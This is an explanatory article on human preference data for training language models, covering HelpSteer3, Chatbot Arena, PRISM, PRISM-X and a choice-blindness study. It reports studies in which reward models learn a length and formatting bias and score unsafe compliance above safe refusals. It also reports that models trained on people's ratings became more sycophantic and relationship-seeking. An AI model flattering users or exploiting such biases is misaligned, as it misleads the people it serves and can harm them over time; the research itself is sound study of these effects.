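This makes the reported agreement hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, which they call strong and attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. The filtering alone could account for most of it. If three raters judged each pair by choosing among the six grades at random, about 28% of pairs would pass the filter, and the weighted kappa among those pairs would be about 0.83. NVIDIA's raters were surely not guessing, but a kappa calculated after filtering can't show how well they agreed. For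 HelpSteer2, the same measure is 0.88 in NVIDIA's released data and 0.39 in the individual labels that Zhang and colleagues analysed, and filtering most likely explains the gap.

Wang and colleagues say that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. The filter treats both cases alike. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives more reasons why raters may disagree. They may share the same values but interpret "helpful" differently, notice different strengths in a mixed response, or judge by surface features when short of time. An unsure rater who has to answer may also record a preference they don't have.

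For code and science, removing outliers probably removes many errors, such as a rater overlooking a bug, but the outlier can also be the only person who ran the code. For general requests, more of the discarded ratings probably reflect legitimate differences, since Zhang and colleagues found that disagreements in HelpSteer2 were mostly about taste. Someone could check this by reading the written reasons for a sample of discarded ratings and counting how many point to a mistake in a response and how many only say that the rater preferred the shorter one.

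### Reward models trained on HelpSteer3

The team trained reward models with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that takes the strength of a preference into account:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" rating affects training as much as three "slightly better" ratings. This weighting restores some of the information that a plain choice leaves out.

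The grades also varied with the company that recruited the raters. Scale AI's raters mostly judged one response "better" than the other, while the grades from Translated's raters clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, or that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality.

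The team tested the reward models on two benchmarks. RM-Bench checks whether a model scores a correct response above one containing an error, sometimes only a single changed word. The correct response has the advantage of greater length or more formatting in the easy items, while the wrong response has it in the hard items. JudgeBench contains pairs of correct and incorrect answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The reward models below all started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 language model.

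| Training data | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9% | 92.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5% | 89.4% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 73.5% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 91.0% | 64.5% | 68.6% |

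Wang and colleagues report a gain of about ten points over the best earlier reward models on both benchmarks. Holding the starting model fixed gives a better test of the data, and in that comparison the best HelpSteer3 models score about five points higher on each benchmark than the model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. No single model achieves both gains, and training on all the parts together gave lower scores than training on the best part alone.

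The English model was strongly biased towards long responses, although raters were supposed to use length only to break ties. The model chose a short correct response over a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect response was long, and to 54.9% when it was also heavily formatted. The accuracy of the model trained on other languages fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3% and then 76.7%.

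This could have happened even if the raters followed the guidelines. Longer responses may often have been more complete, and the reward model could then have learned to treat length as a sign of quality. The guidelines also told raters to prefer whichever response was easier to read, including through formatting such as lists and tables.

The code results show more directly how instructions can affect a reward model. The model trained only on code comparisons got 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their raters also considered comments and style, as instructed, whereas the benchmark measures only whether the program works.

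### Policies trained with these reward models

The team then used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 by reinforcement learning. Their method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, sampled four responses to each prompt and raised the probability of a response if it scored above the average of the other three. The table compares the results with those from an older NVIDIA reward model.

| Reward model used | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena Hard | WildBench |
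|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Older NVIDIA reward model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

All three reward models improved the policy, but the one with the highest RM-Bench score improved it least, and the one more affected by response length improved it most. AI models grade the responses in all three tests. If they also give higher grades to long, well-formatted responses, part of the improvement may be in style. The prompts could matter too, because each policy trained on the prompts that went with its reward model. NVIDIA would have to show specialists the new responses to find out whether they prefer them.

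### Chatbot Arena: a vote with no stated criterion

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees responses from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either one, call a tie or mark both as bad. Arena doesn't screen its visitors or ask them to explain their votes. Like Anthropic's raters, visitors judge responses to their own prompts.

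Arena uses the votes to rank models. It fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each score belongs to a whole language model, not to a single response, and converts the fitted strength $\beta$ into a rating:

$$\text{rating} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, leaving out ties.

The site had collected around three million votes by early 2025 and publishes some of them with the conversations. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes a release of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, covering 53 models and 126 language labels.

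Chatbot Arena's visitors aren't a cross-section of the public. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), they are disproportionately software developers and like puzzles. In one release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

### Finding out what voters reward

Since visitors give no reasons, researchers have to infer them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose principles, such as "select the more polite output", that might explain a set of comparisons. They kept the principles that helped a language model reproduce the original choices.

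In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a three-step method that doesn't rely on a language model to guess the reasons.

1. An embedding model converts each response into a long list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each difference from a few building blocks, called features. It has 32 features to choose from and uses about four per pair.
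2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes in words how the responses differ. A second language model applies this description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the description reliably matches it.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

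The resulting features are simple but capture much of what can be predicted, with an average AUC of 0.67 across the datasets, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the full text. The team also checked the features against reasons that raters had written for one dataset, which the method had not used. In 60% of cases, at least one of the pair's active features matched the stated reason, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

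The method finds correlations, so a feature that predicts votes may not be what persuaded the voters. The team also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so the findings apply only to other kinds of questions.

### Formatting, jokes and refusals

Arena's voters like formatting. Responses with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than expected from their length alone. Movva and colleagues controlled for length because many datasets already show a preference for longer responses. Without this control, features resembling length appeared among the predictors of preference.

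According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), formatting was also a relevant difference between the two responses in 71% of general Arena comparisons, compared with 47% in MultiPref and 20% in PRISM, a dataset about contested values.

Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. The table gives examples from Movva and colleagues, with the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
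|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
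| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several datasets to train one model, so conflicting preferences may partly cancel out or affect the model unpredictably.

A large effect can also be misleading. Community Alignment's raters seem to dislike sustainability, yet three quarters of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model might still learn to penalise the topic when someone asks about it.

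How developers generate the responses limits which preferences raters can express. If every response takes the same view, raters can't show whether they would prefer another. Community Alignment and PRISM both told raters to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses reflecting different values, and these differed mainly in content.

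Movva and colleagues also found that raters in Community Alignment disagreed most about whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Careful recruitment wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement, because neither preference is a mistake. A filter that keeps only the ratings closest together would often hide it.

### Relabelling the votes against refusals

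Voters' dislike of refusals was the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found on Arena. In the strongest examples they read, one response had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the second. Voters still preferred sexual content when the team excluded every pair containing an explicit refusal. *Feedback Forensics* similarly finds that Arena voters show little or no preference for less harmful responses and, unlike raters in MultiPref and PRISM, don't favour politeness.

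This is unsurprising, because the person who votes on Arena is the person who made the request, and a refusal gives them nothing. Some visitors are presumably testing what the models will do, and vote for the one that complies. Their votes don't show that they would want an assistant to answer such requests from everybody, but a reward model trained on the votes can't distinguish wanting that from preferring an answer in a test.

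Movva and colleagues tested the effect of reversing the most extreme of these votes. They trained a small, 3-billion-parameter reward model on Arena data and evaluated it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. With the original votes, it was right on 8.9% of the safety items, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to score unsafe responses above safe ones. After they swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy on the safety items rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original margin of error.

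This is good evidence that a fairly small number of comparisons caused the problem, because the researchers changed only the labels on those comparisons. But the corrected model still got more than half of the safety items wrong, and the researchers didn't train a policy with it. They also replaced the visitors' judgement with their own, which is easy to defend when a response helps with a crime but harder when a model refuses a harmless request, because the visitors are then right to object.

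Relabelling the votes that involve refusals also changes which models look best. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model rated 112 points above another is expected to win about 66% of the votes between them.

### Training on Arena data

A high Arena ranking brings publicity, so developers have a reason to train for it. Singh and colleagues estimated how much such training could help. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on 500 difficult English prompts from the site, and an AI judge compared the responses with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

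| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. The gain on Arena prompts is too large to dismiss, even with one training run for each mixture. The evidence for overfitting is weaker, because a model can get better at open-ended conversation without learning more facts. A test on conversations from another source would show how much of the improvement is specific to Arena.

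Another limitation of the experiment is that it measures the benefit of training on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, not on their votes. The model was fine-tuned on samples from Arena conversations but not trained on which response had won, and an AI judge scored the results. Visitors' questions are fairly predictable, since 7.3% of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received from the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

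A developer can also use the votes without training on them. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score is like reranking, but it selects among models instead of responses. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will be partly luck. Singh and colleagues estimate that testing 50 identical versions, with 3,000 votes each, would add about 18 points to the published rating.

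Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena disputes some of the findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says that open models account for 40.9% of its activity, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. They separately estimate 29.7% for models with public weights but more restrictive licences, which brings the total to about 39%, close to Arena's figure.

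### Human comparisons in current training

Developers now have several alternatives to asking a person which response is better. In maths, a program can check the final answer and label a correct response as the winner. A program can also check whether a response follows a precise instruction, such as starting every sentence with the letter g. Wang and colleagues note that developers who use these automatic rewards still stress the need for human feedback when a program can't check the result, as with the pace or plot of a story.

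An AI judge can also replace human raters, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two preference datasets from 2023. This is cheap, but the data can only be as good as the judge. GPT-4 picked the right response 86% of the time on the first version of RewardBench, well behind the best reward models trained on human comparisons, and it tends to favour its own writing.

NVIDIA also combined the two approaches. It gave a language model a written rubric that defines each helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and each grade of preference. The model wrote an analysis of both responses before scoring them, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the human raters' scores. A model trained this way on the multilingual data scored highest on RM-Bench, at 84.2%, and one trained on all the data scored highest on JudgeBench, at 75.1%. Both scores were slightly higher than those of the best ordinary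 reward models. Averaging 32 judgements from each model raised them to 85.5% and 78.6%. But a single judgement takes more than 100 times as much computing as an ordinary reward model's score, which Wang and colleagues consider impractical for reinforcement learning.

Human comparisons remain a substantial business. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, even though they could use the strongest models as judges. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks, with more data discarded from the early batches than from the later ones.

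Buyers usually want raters to compare responses from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because each model has its own tendencies and faults. Neither HelpSteer3 nor Arena can offer this to an outside developer. NVIDIA's results with Llama 3.3 show that comparisons of other models' responses can still be useful.

Companies also collect choices from ordinary users. ChatGPT, for example, has sometimes shown people two responses and asked which they prefer. Lambert says some products use these choices to train future models, while others use them only for evaluation. Data contracts often forbid developers by default from publishing the data they buy. Lambert says it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

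## PRISM and PRISM-X: personal taste in preference data

HelpSteer3's filter removes many of the cases where raters disagree, and Chatbot Arena's public votes come with very little information about the voters, so neither is much use for finding out whether people who disagree want different things. PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023, links every rating to a profile of the rater. For a follow-up called PRISM-X, researchers trained models on these ratings and asked some of the same people to judge the results.

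### What participants said they wanted

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. In a survey, participants used sliders to rate how important various qualities of an AI's responses were to them. Nearly everyone wanted responses to be factual, well written and helpful, and these qualities averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Participants were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. They also described in their own words how an AI should behave.

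Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to models. The team asked each of them for six conversations: two on any subject, two about something connected to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants wouldn't anchor on it in later ratings. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and the participant rated two of its responses at each later turn.

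The team gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted participants' own judgements. They did tell the models to stay within 50 words, so that differences in length would affect the ratings less.

Kirk and colleagues used a slider because it encourages people to be subjective, it records how strongly they prefer one response to another, and researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. However, rating takes more thought than choosing, which adds noise, and different people use the scale differently.

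### From ratings to pairs

In an invented example, a participant asks whether it's rude to refuse food at a relative's house, and rates four responses.

| Response | Rating |
|---|---|
| A: explains some customs and suggests polite phrases | 82 |
| B: says in one sentence that a friendly "no, thank you" is fine | 74 |
| C: says only that it depends on the culture | 40 |
| D: declines to give an opinion | 9 |

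These four ratings give six pairs: A over B, C and D, B over C and D, and C over D. A single choice of the best response, as in Sparrow's task, would have given only the first three. Converting the ratings to pairs also removes differences in how people use the slider. Two people who put the responses in the same order produce the same pairs, even if one rates everything between 60 and 100 and the other between 10 and 50.

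But the ordinary Bradley–Terry and DPO losses ignore the size of the gap, so A's 8-point win over B counts as much as its 73-point win over D. A developer can keep some of this information by adding a margin $m$ that grows with the gap in ratings:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

If the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the two scores further apart when the participant clearly preferred one response.

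Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, turned PRISM into about 57,900 pairs and used the rating gaps when training their reward models. They trained the same small model on 25 different subsets of the participants to compare its predictions for each pair with and without that participant's data in training. On pairs it had trained on, the model predicted the choice much better if the rating gap was wide. On pairs from unseen participants, the gap made little difference. The model had apparently memorised which pairs had a clear winner without learning much about what makes a response clearly better.

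### What pooling does to a minority taste

Suppose ten people ask the same question and each rates a long response and a short one. Seven mildly prefer the long response, rating it 70 and the short one 60. The other three strongly prefer the short response, rating it 90 and the long one 20.

Pooling their pairs gives seven wins to the long response and three to the short one. As with the earlier 60/40 split, training can widen the majority's lead. If the starting model produced both responses equally often, the best policy with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would produce the long one in 84% of the cases where it produced either. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, that share would be more than 99.9%, so the three people who dislike long responses would almost never get a short one.

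Averaging the ratings reverses the result, because the short response averages 69 and the long one 55. The new result would be fairer if a rating of 90 meant the same thing to everyone, but nobody can check that from the ratings alone.

A pooled model can still serve a minority whose questions differ from other people's. If the three people who like short responses mostly ask for recipes, and the other seven mostly ask about politics, the model can learn to give short responses about recipes. Pooling works worst when people want different responses to the same question. PRISM has many such cases. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked nearly the same question about whether God exists.

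The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on pooled data had trouble with both kinds of minority taste in these examples. They learned that longer responses that do what the user asks tend to win. When a participant preferred a very brief response, the models could memorise that case but usually got similar cases wrong for new participants. On politically charged questions, where the choice could depend on the participant's own position, the models were only moderately accurate even on their training pairs.

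Who is in the pool also matters. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody, based on the group's average ratings. In the United States, groups of 100 white participants tended to choose models that did better with the population as a whole, but worse with non-white participants, than the models chosen by representative groups of the same size.

No model suited everyone. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being chosen when it appeared with three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice, but people still chose another model more often than not. Some of these choices must have been noise rather than taste, since participants often rated several responses similarly.

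### Stated priorities and actual ratings

If people differ, a developer could ask them what they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to test how well people's answers match their ratings. They analysed 29,347 responses to opening messages, rated by 1,396 participants. They compared only responses to the same message, and accounted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

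Some of the features that mattered most were not in the survey. The table shows how much a participant's rating changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation and the other features stayed the same.

| Feature of the response | Change in rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Freedom from cut-off sentences and repetition | +1.58 |
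| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect on ratings, even though the models had been told to keep to 50 words. On controversial topics, length mattered more and refusal language lowered ratings less than in unguided conversations. These are associations, so people may have rated longer responses higher for their extra information rather than their length. Together, all the features, the model and the screen position explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings of responses to the same message.

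Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who said a quality was important also rewarded it more. The result depended on how the researchers measured the quality.

They first measured each quality by a simple property of the text. For factual content, they counted numbers and capitalised words, which is crude because a false claim full of names and dates would score highly. For helpfulness, they used the response's similarity to the user's message. On average across seven qualities, people's stated priorities had no effect on how much these properties raised their ratings (0.00 rating points).

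The second measure combined all 12 text features, each weighted by how well it predicted participants' opinions of the responses they had chosen. This time, people rewarded a quality slightly more if they had given it a higher priority, by an average of 0.33 points for each standard deviation of priority. Under a stricter calculation of the uncertainty, however, the effect could still be zero.

The third measure scored responses using other participants' opinions of the model. If they had found a model's responses factual, every response from that model got a high score for factual content. The effect rose to 0.85 points, and this time it was clearly above zero. It was also specific to the quality in question, since it disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

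The third result suggests that people know what they want, at least to some extent, though the first alone would suggest they don't. The third also suggests that counting capitalised words is a poor way to measure what people mean by "factual". Participants saw longer responses as more factual, but this was hardly true of responses with more numbers and names. Averaging many people's opinions also removes noise, which may explain part of the third measure's advantage. None of the measures show whether the responses were true.

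Requests for specific changes, such as "keep it short", seem to be more informative about length preferences than a helpfulness slider. Participants wrote comments after each conversation, and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, while 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who asked for shorter responses gave less weight to length in their other conversations. The association held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations to predict later ratings. The estimate is probably imperfect, because the software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of such requests.

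### Why personal information barely improved predictions

Participants differed in how much they valued length. The weight they gave it averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in 11 preferred shorter responses, other things being equal.

Those people are hard to identify. Participants had a median of six conversations and rated about 21 opening responses each, which is very little data for estimating a dozen personal weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated the weights separately from two halves of a participant's conversations, the two sets were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Their simulations showed that this would happen even if the differences between people were real and stable.

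The researchers then tried to predict which of two responses a participant would rate higher in a conversation they had set aside. A pooled model, which used no information about the participant, was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how additions to the model changed its accuracy.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the participant's comments about length and formatting | +0.13 |
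| Add the participant's past taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

An improvement of 0.13 percentage points is one more correct prediction in about 770, compared with one in 90 for the better pooled model. The flexible model could learn patterns from everybody's ratings, such as a feature that helps only up to a point or only alongside another, while the personal additions relied on a few ratings or on broad statements about a person. Demographic information made predictions worse, probably because the model learned accidental patterns that didn't hold for new participants.

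These results show how little the tested methods gained from about six short conversations per person. The 0.13-point figure is not a general limit on what personal information could add. The results also show that a personalised system should be compared with a strong pooled model, since it could easily beat a weak one for reasons unrelated to personal taste.

### PRISM-X: four models tested blind

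Predicting ratings only indirectly tests whether personal data makes a better assistant. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants, born in 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which.

- The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained on its own preference data.
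- The pooled model was the same model after further training with DPO on pairs from all PRISM participants.
- The personal model trained on the same pairs but also learned something about each participant.
- The prompted model received a description of the participant in its instructions. This was either basic demographics or a longer profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's PRISM data. Some participants got a version with 8 billion parameters and others one with 70 billion.

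The personal model stored what it learned about each participant as ten "soft tokens". These act like extra words in front of the participant's message, except that they are lists of numbers adjusted in training and don't correspond to real words. To save data, the model built every participant's tokens by mixing ten shared sets in different proportions. For each pair, the loss was

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{own tokens}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{generic tokens})$$

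The first half fits the model to the individual, and the second fits it to everyone, which also gives it a sensible default for new people. Neither half uses the size of the gap between two ratings.

Each participant took part in four rounds. Three repeated the conversation types from PRISM, and the fourth, on emotional well-being, was new. In each round, participants wrote an opening message, saw the four models' responses and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and saying how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

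| Model | Favourite opening response | Odds of being the favourite, relative to base | Rating, relative to base | Weekly price, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on PRISM clearly helped. Odds of 1.46 mean that the personal model's opening response would beat the base model's about 59% of the time. The training also helped in conversations about emotional well-being, which were not in the training data.

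The model trained on pooled data achieved about three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The remaining difference of 1.46 points out of 100 was statistically significant but small. In opening choices, the personal model would beat the pooled one only about 53% of the time, a difference of borderline significance. Rankings after full conversations showed no significant difference between the two.

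This fits what Chen and colleagues found with a different method, although both studies drew on the same PRISM ratings. The pooled model may also have captured some personal taste. If returning participants asked the same sorts of questions as in 2023, the model could have learned which responses suit those questions, and therefore the people who ask them.

### Longer, more agreeable and more personal in tone

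The two models trained on PRISM wrote longer responses than the other two. Their opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. The average difference was 71 characters in the opening response and 297 over a whole conversation. All four models had instructions to stay around 50 words.

Each additional 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being the participant's favourite by 1.57. When the team adjusted for length, the pooled model's odds relative to the base model fell from 1.31 to 1.02, so its advantage in opening choices nearly disappeared. The personal model's odds fell from 1.46 to 1.14. The prompted model's rose from 0.80 to 0.98, so its lower odds were mostly due to its short responses.

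A longer response may also say more that is useful, so the adjustment doesn't prove that the pooled model's advantage was only padding. People picked the personal model's opening responses slightly more often than the pooled model's, and length can't explain this difference, because it stayed about the same after the adjustment. But the adjustment halved the gap between the two models in the ratings of whole conversations and eliminated it in the rankings. Length is harder to interpret in those cases, since people may have talked more to the models they liked.

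To measure other changes, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete details suited to the user. The second column below compares the two models trained on PRISM with the other two. The third column shows how much a participant's rating rose for each extra point on a trait, holding the other traits and length constant.

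| Trait | Effect of training on PRISM (1–10 scale) | Change in participant's rating per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |

So training on people's ratings increased traits that people rated highly, including two that could harm them over time. The increases were modest. In unguided conversations, for example, the average sycophancy score was about 2.2 before training on PRISM, so an increase of 0.50 still left it near the bottom of the scale. Multiplying the two columns suggests that the added specificity raised ratings by about 2.2 points and the added sycophancy by about 1.1, so specificity seems to have contributed more to the trained models' popularity.

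GPT-5.4 gave very similar scores when it graded the same conversations again, but people might distinguish warmth from flattery differently. The study also measured only immediate reactions, so it can't show whether the more agreeable models were worse for anyone.

### Would separate models serve people better?

The best argument for personal models is that people's preferences really do differ, and a pooled model can't satisfy everyone. About one person in 11 may prefer shorter responses, and more pooled data won't help a model identify them. The personal model in PRISM-X was at least as popular as the pooled one on every measure of preference, and it needed only ten extra tokens per person.

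The evidence for models tailored to groups is weaker. In PRISM, the popularity of models varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But Kirk and colleagues warn that rankings based on 100 people are noisy, and some of the regional samples were about that size or smaller. People in different regions also asked about different things. Including demographics lowered accuracy in the prediction study, and in PRISM-X the prompts that used only demographics got lower ratings than those with a fuller profile. Someone's age and country seem to reveal little about which response they will like.

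There is still reason to recruit a diverse pool, because the white-only samples show that leaving people out can make a shared model worse for them, even if a separate model for each group would gain little. The pooled model in PRISM-X was trained on data from people in many countries who often wanted different things, and most of the benefit still reached individuals.

PRISM-X could understate the benefit of personal data because of its sample. Only about a third of the original participants came back. Of these, 63% described themselves as white, about 42% were born in the United Kingdom or the United States, and only 14 came from the study's Asia region. People whose tastes differ most from the majority may have the most to gain, and a sample like this contains few of them.

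The models were also small and the conversations short. A model with 8 billion parameters may not be capable enough to follow a subtle preference, and 50 words leave so little room that someone who likes worked examples or a particular style of argument would hardly notice the difference. Technical errors affected about 7% of conversations and were more common with the pooled model than with the others, though the main results held up under several ways of handling them.

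The poor result for prompting should be interpreted with particular caution, because commercial assistants usually personalise by putting saved information about the user into the prompt, and they use far more capable models. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better with such models.

A better test would collect many more ratings from each person, have different people rate the same responses, and allow full-length responses over weeks of use. Simulated users would cost less but are a poor substitute. When GPT-4o played each participant, using their profile and reading the same conversations, it picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users got the overall order of the four models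 nearly right, which is enough for choosing a pooled model but not for learning what one person likes.

In the meantime, developers can let people state concrete preferences. On a scale of 0 to 100, PRISM-X participants gave an average acceptability of 74 to methods that use their written instructions or ratings, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or facial expressions. A setting for response length would fit these ratings, and people's requests about length do match what they reward.

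## Swapped and repeated choices: how stable a rater's judgement is

PRISM's participants liked different responses, but a dataset that records each choice once can't show how much of that difference is taste. Some of it may arise because the same person would choose differently a week later. Researchers have tested for this instability by secretly swapping a person's choice to see whether they notice, and by asking for the same judgement again.

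### Swapped choices

Psychologists call the failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness". In a 2005 experiment, people chose between faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the same swap on the kind of comparison that trains dialogue agents.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For ten of the pairs, participants then saw a page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

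Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that traced the name to Venus, which shines like a star in the morning and came to be associated with the Devil. The next page instead showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing the line about brightness.

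| What the participant's reason referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected response now on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models did most of this sorting, so the lines between the last three groups are approximate.

### What a missed swap shows

The website recorded each choice before it made the swap, and a developer would have trained on that original choice. A participant's failure to notice a different text afterwards doesn't show that the original choice was wrong or arbitrary. The swap was also hard to spot because the page showed a single unlabelled response with nothing to compare it with. Some pairs may also have been quite similar, since Wu excluded only those with nearly identical wording.

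The reasons in the second row of the table suggest that many choices had a real basis. In about a third of the swaps, participants gave a reason that fitted the response they had actually picked, so they apparently still remembered what they had liked about it. Nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a final questionnaire. Wu argues that silent noticing makes no practical difference, because a rater who says nothing lets the wrong label through. That would hold if annotation software often swapped people's choices, but these swaps were introduced by the experiment.

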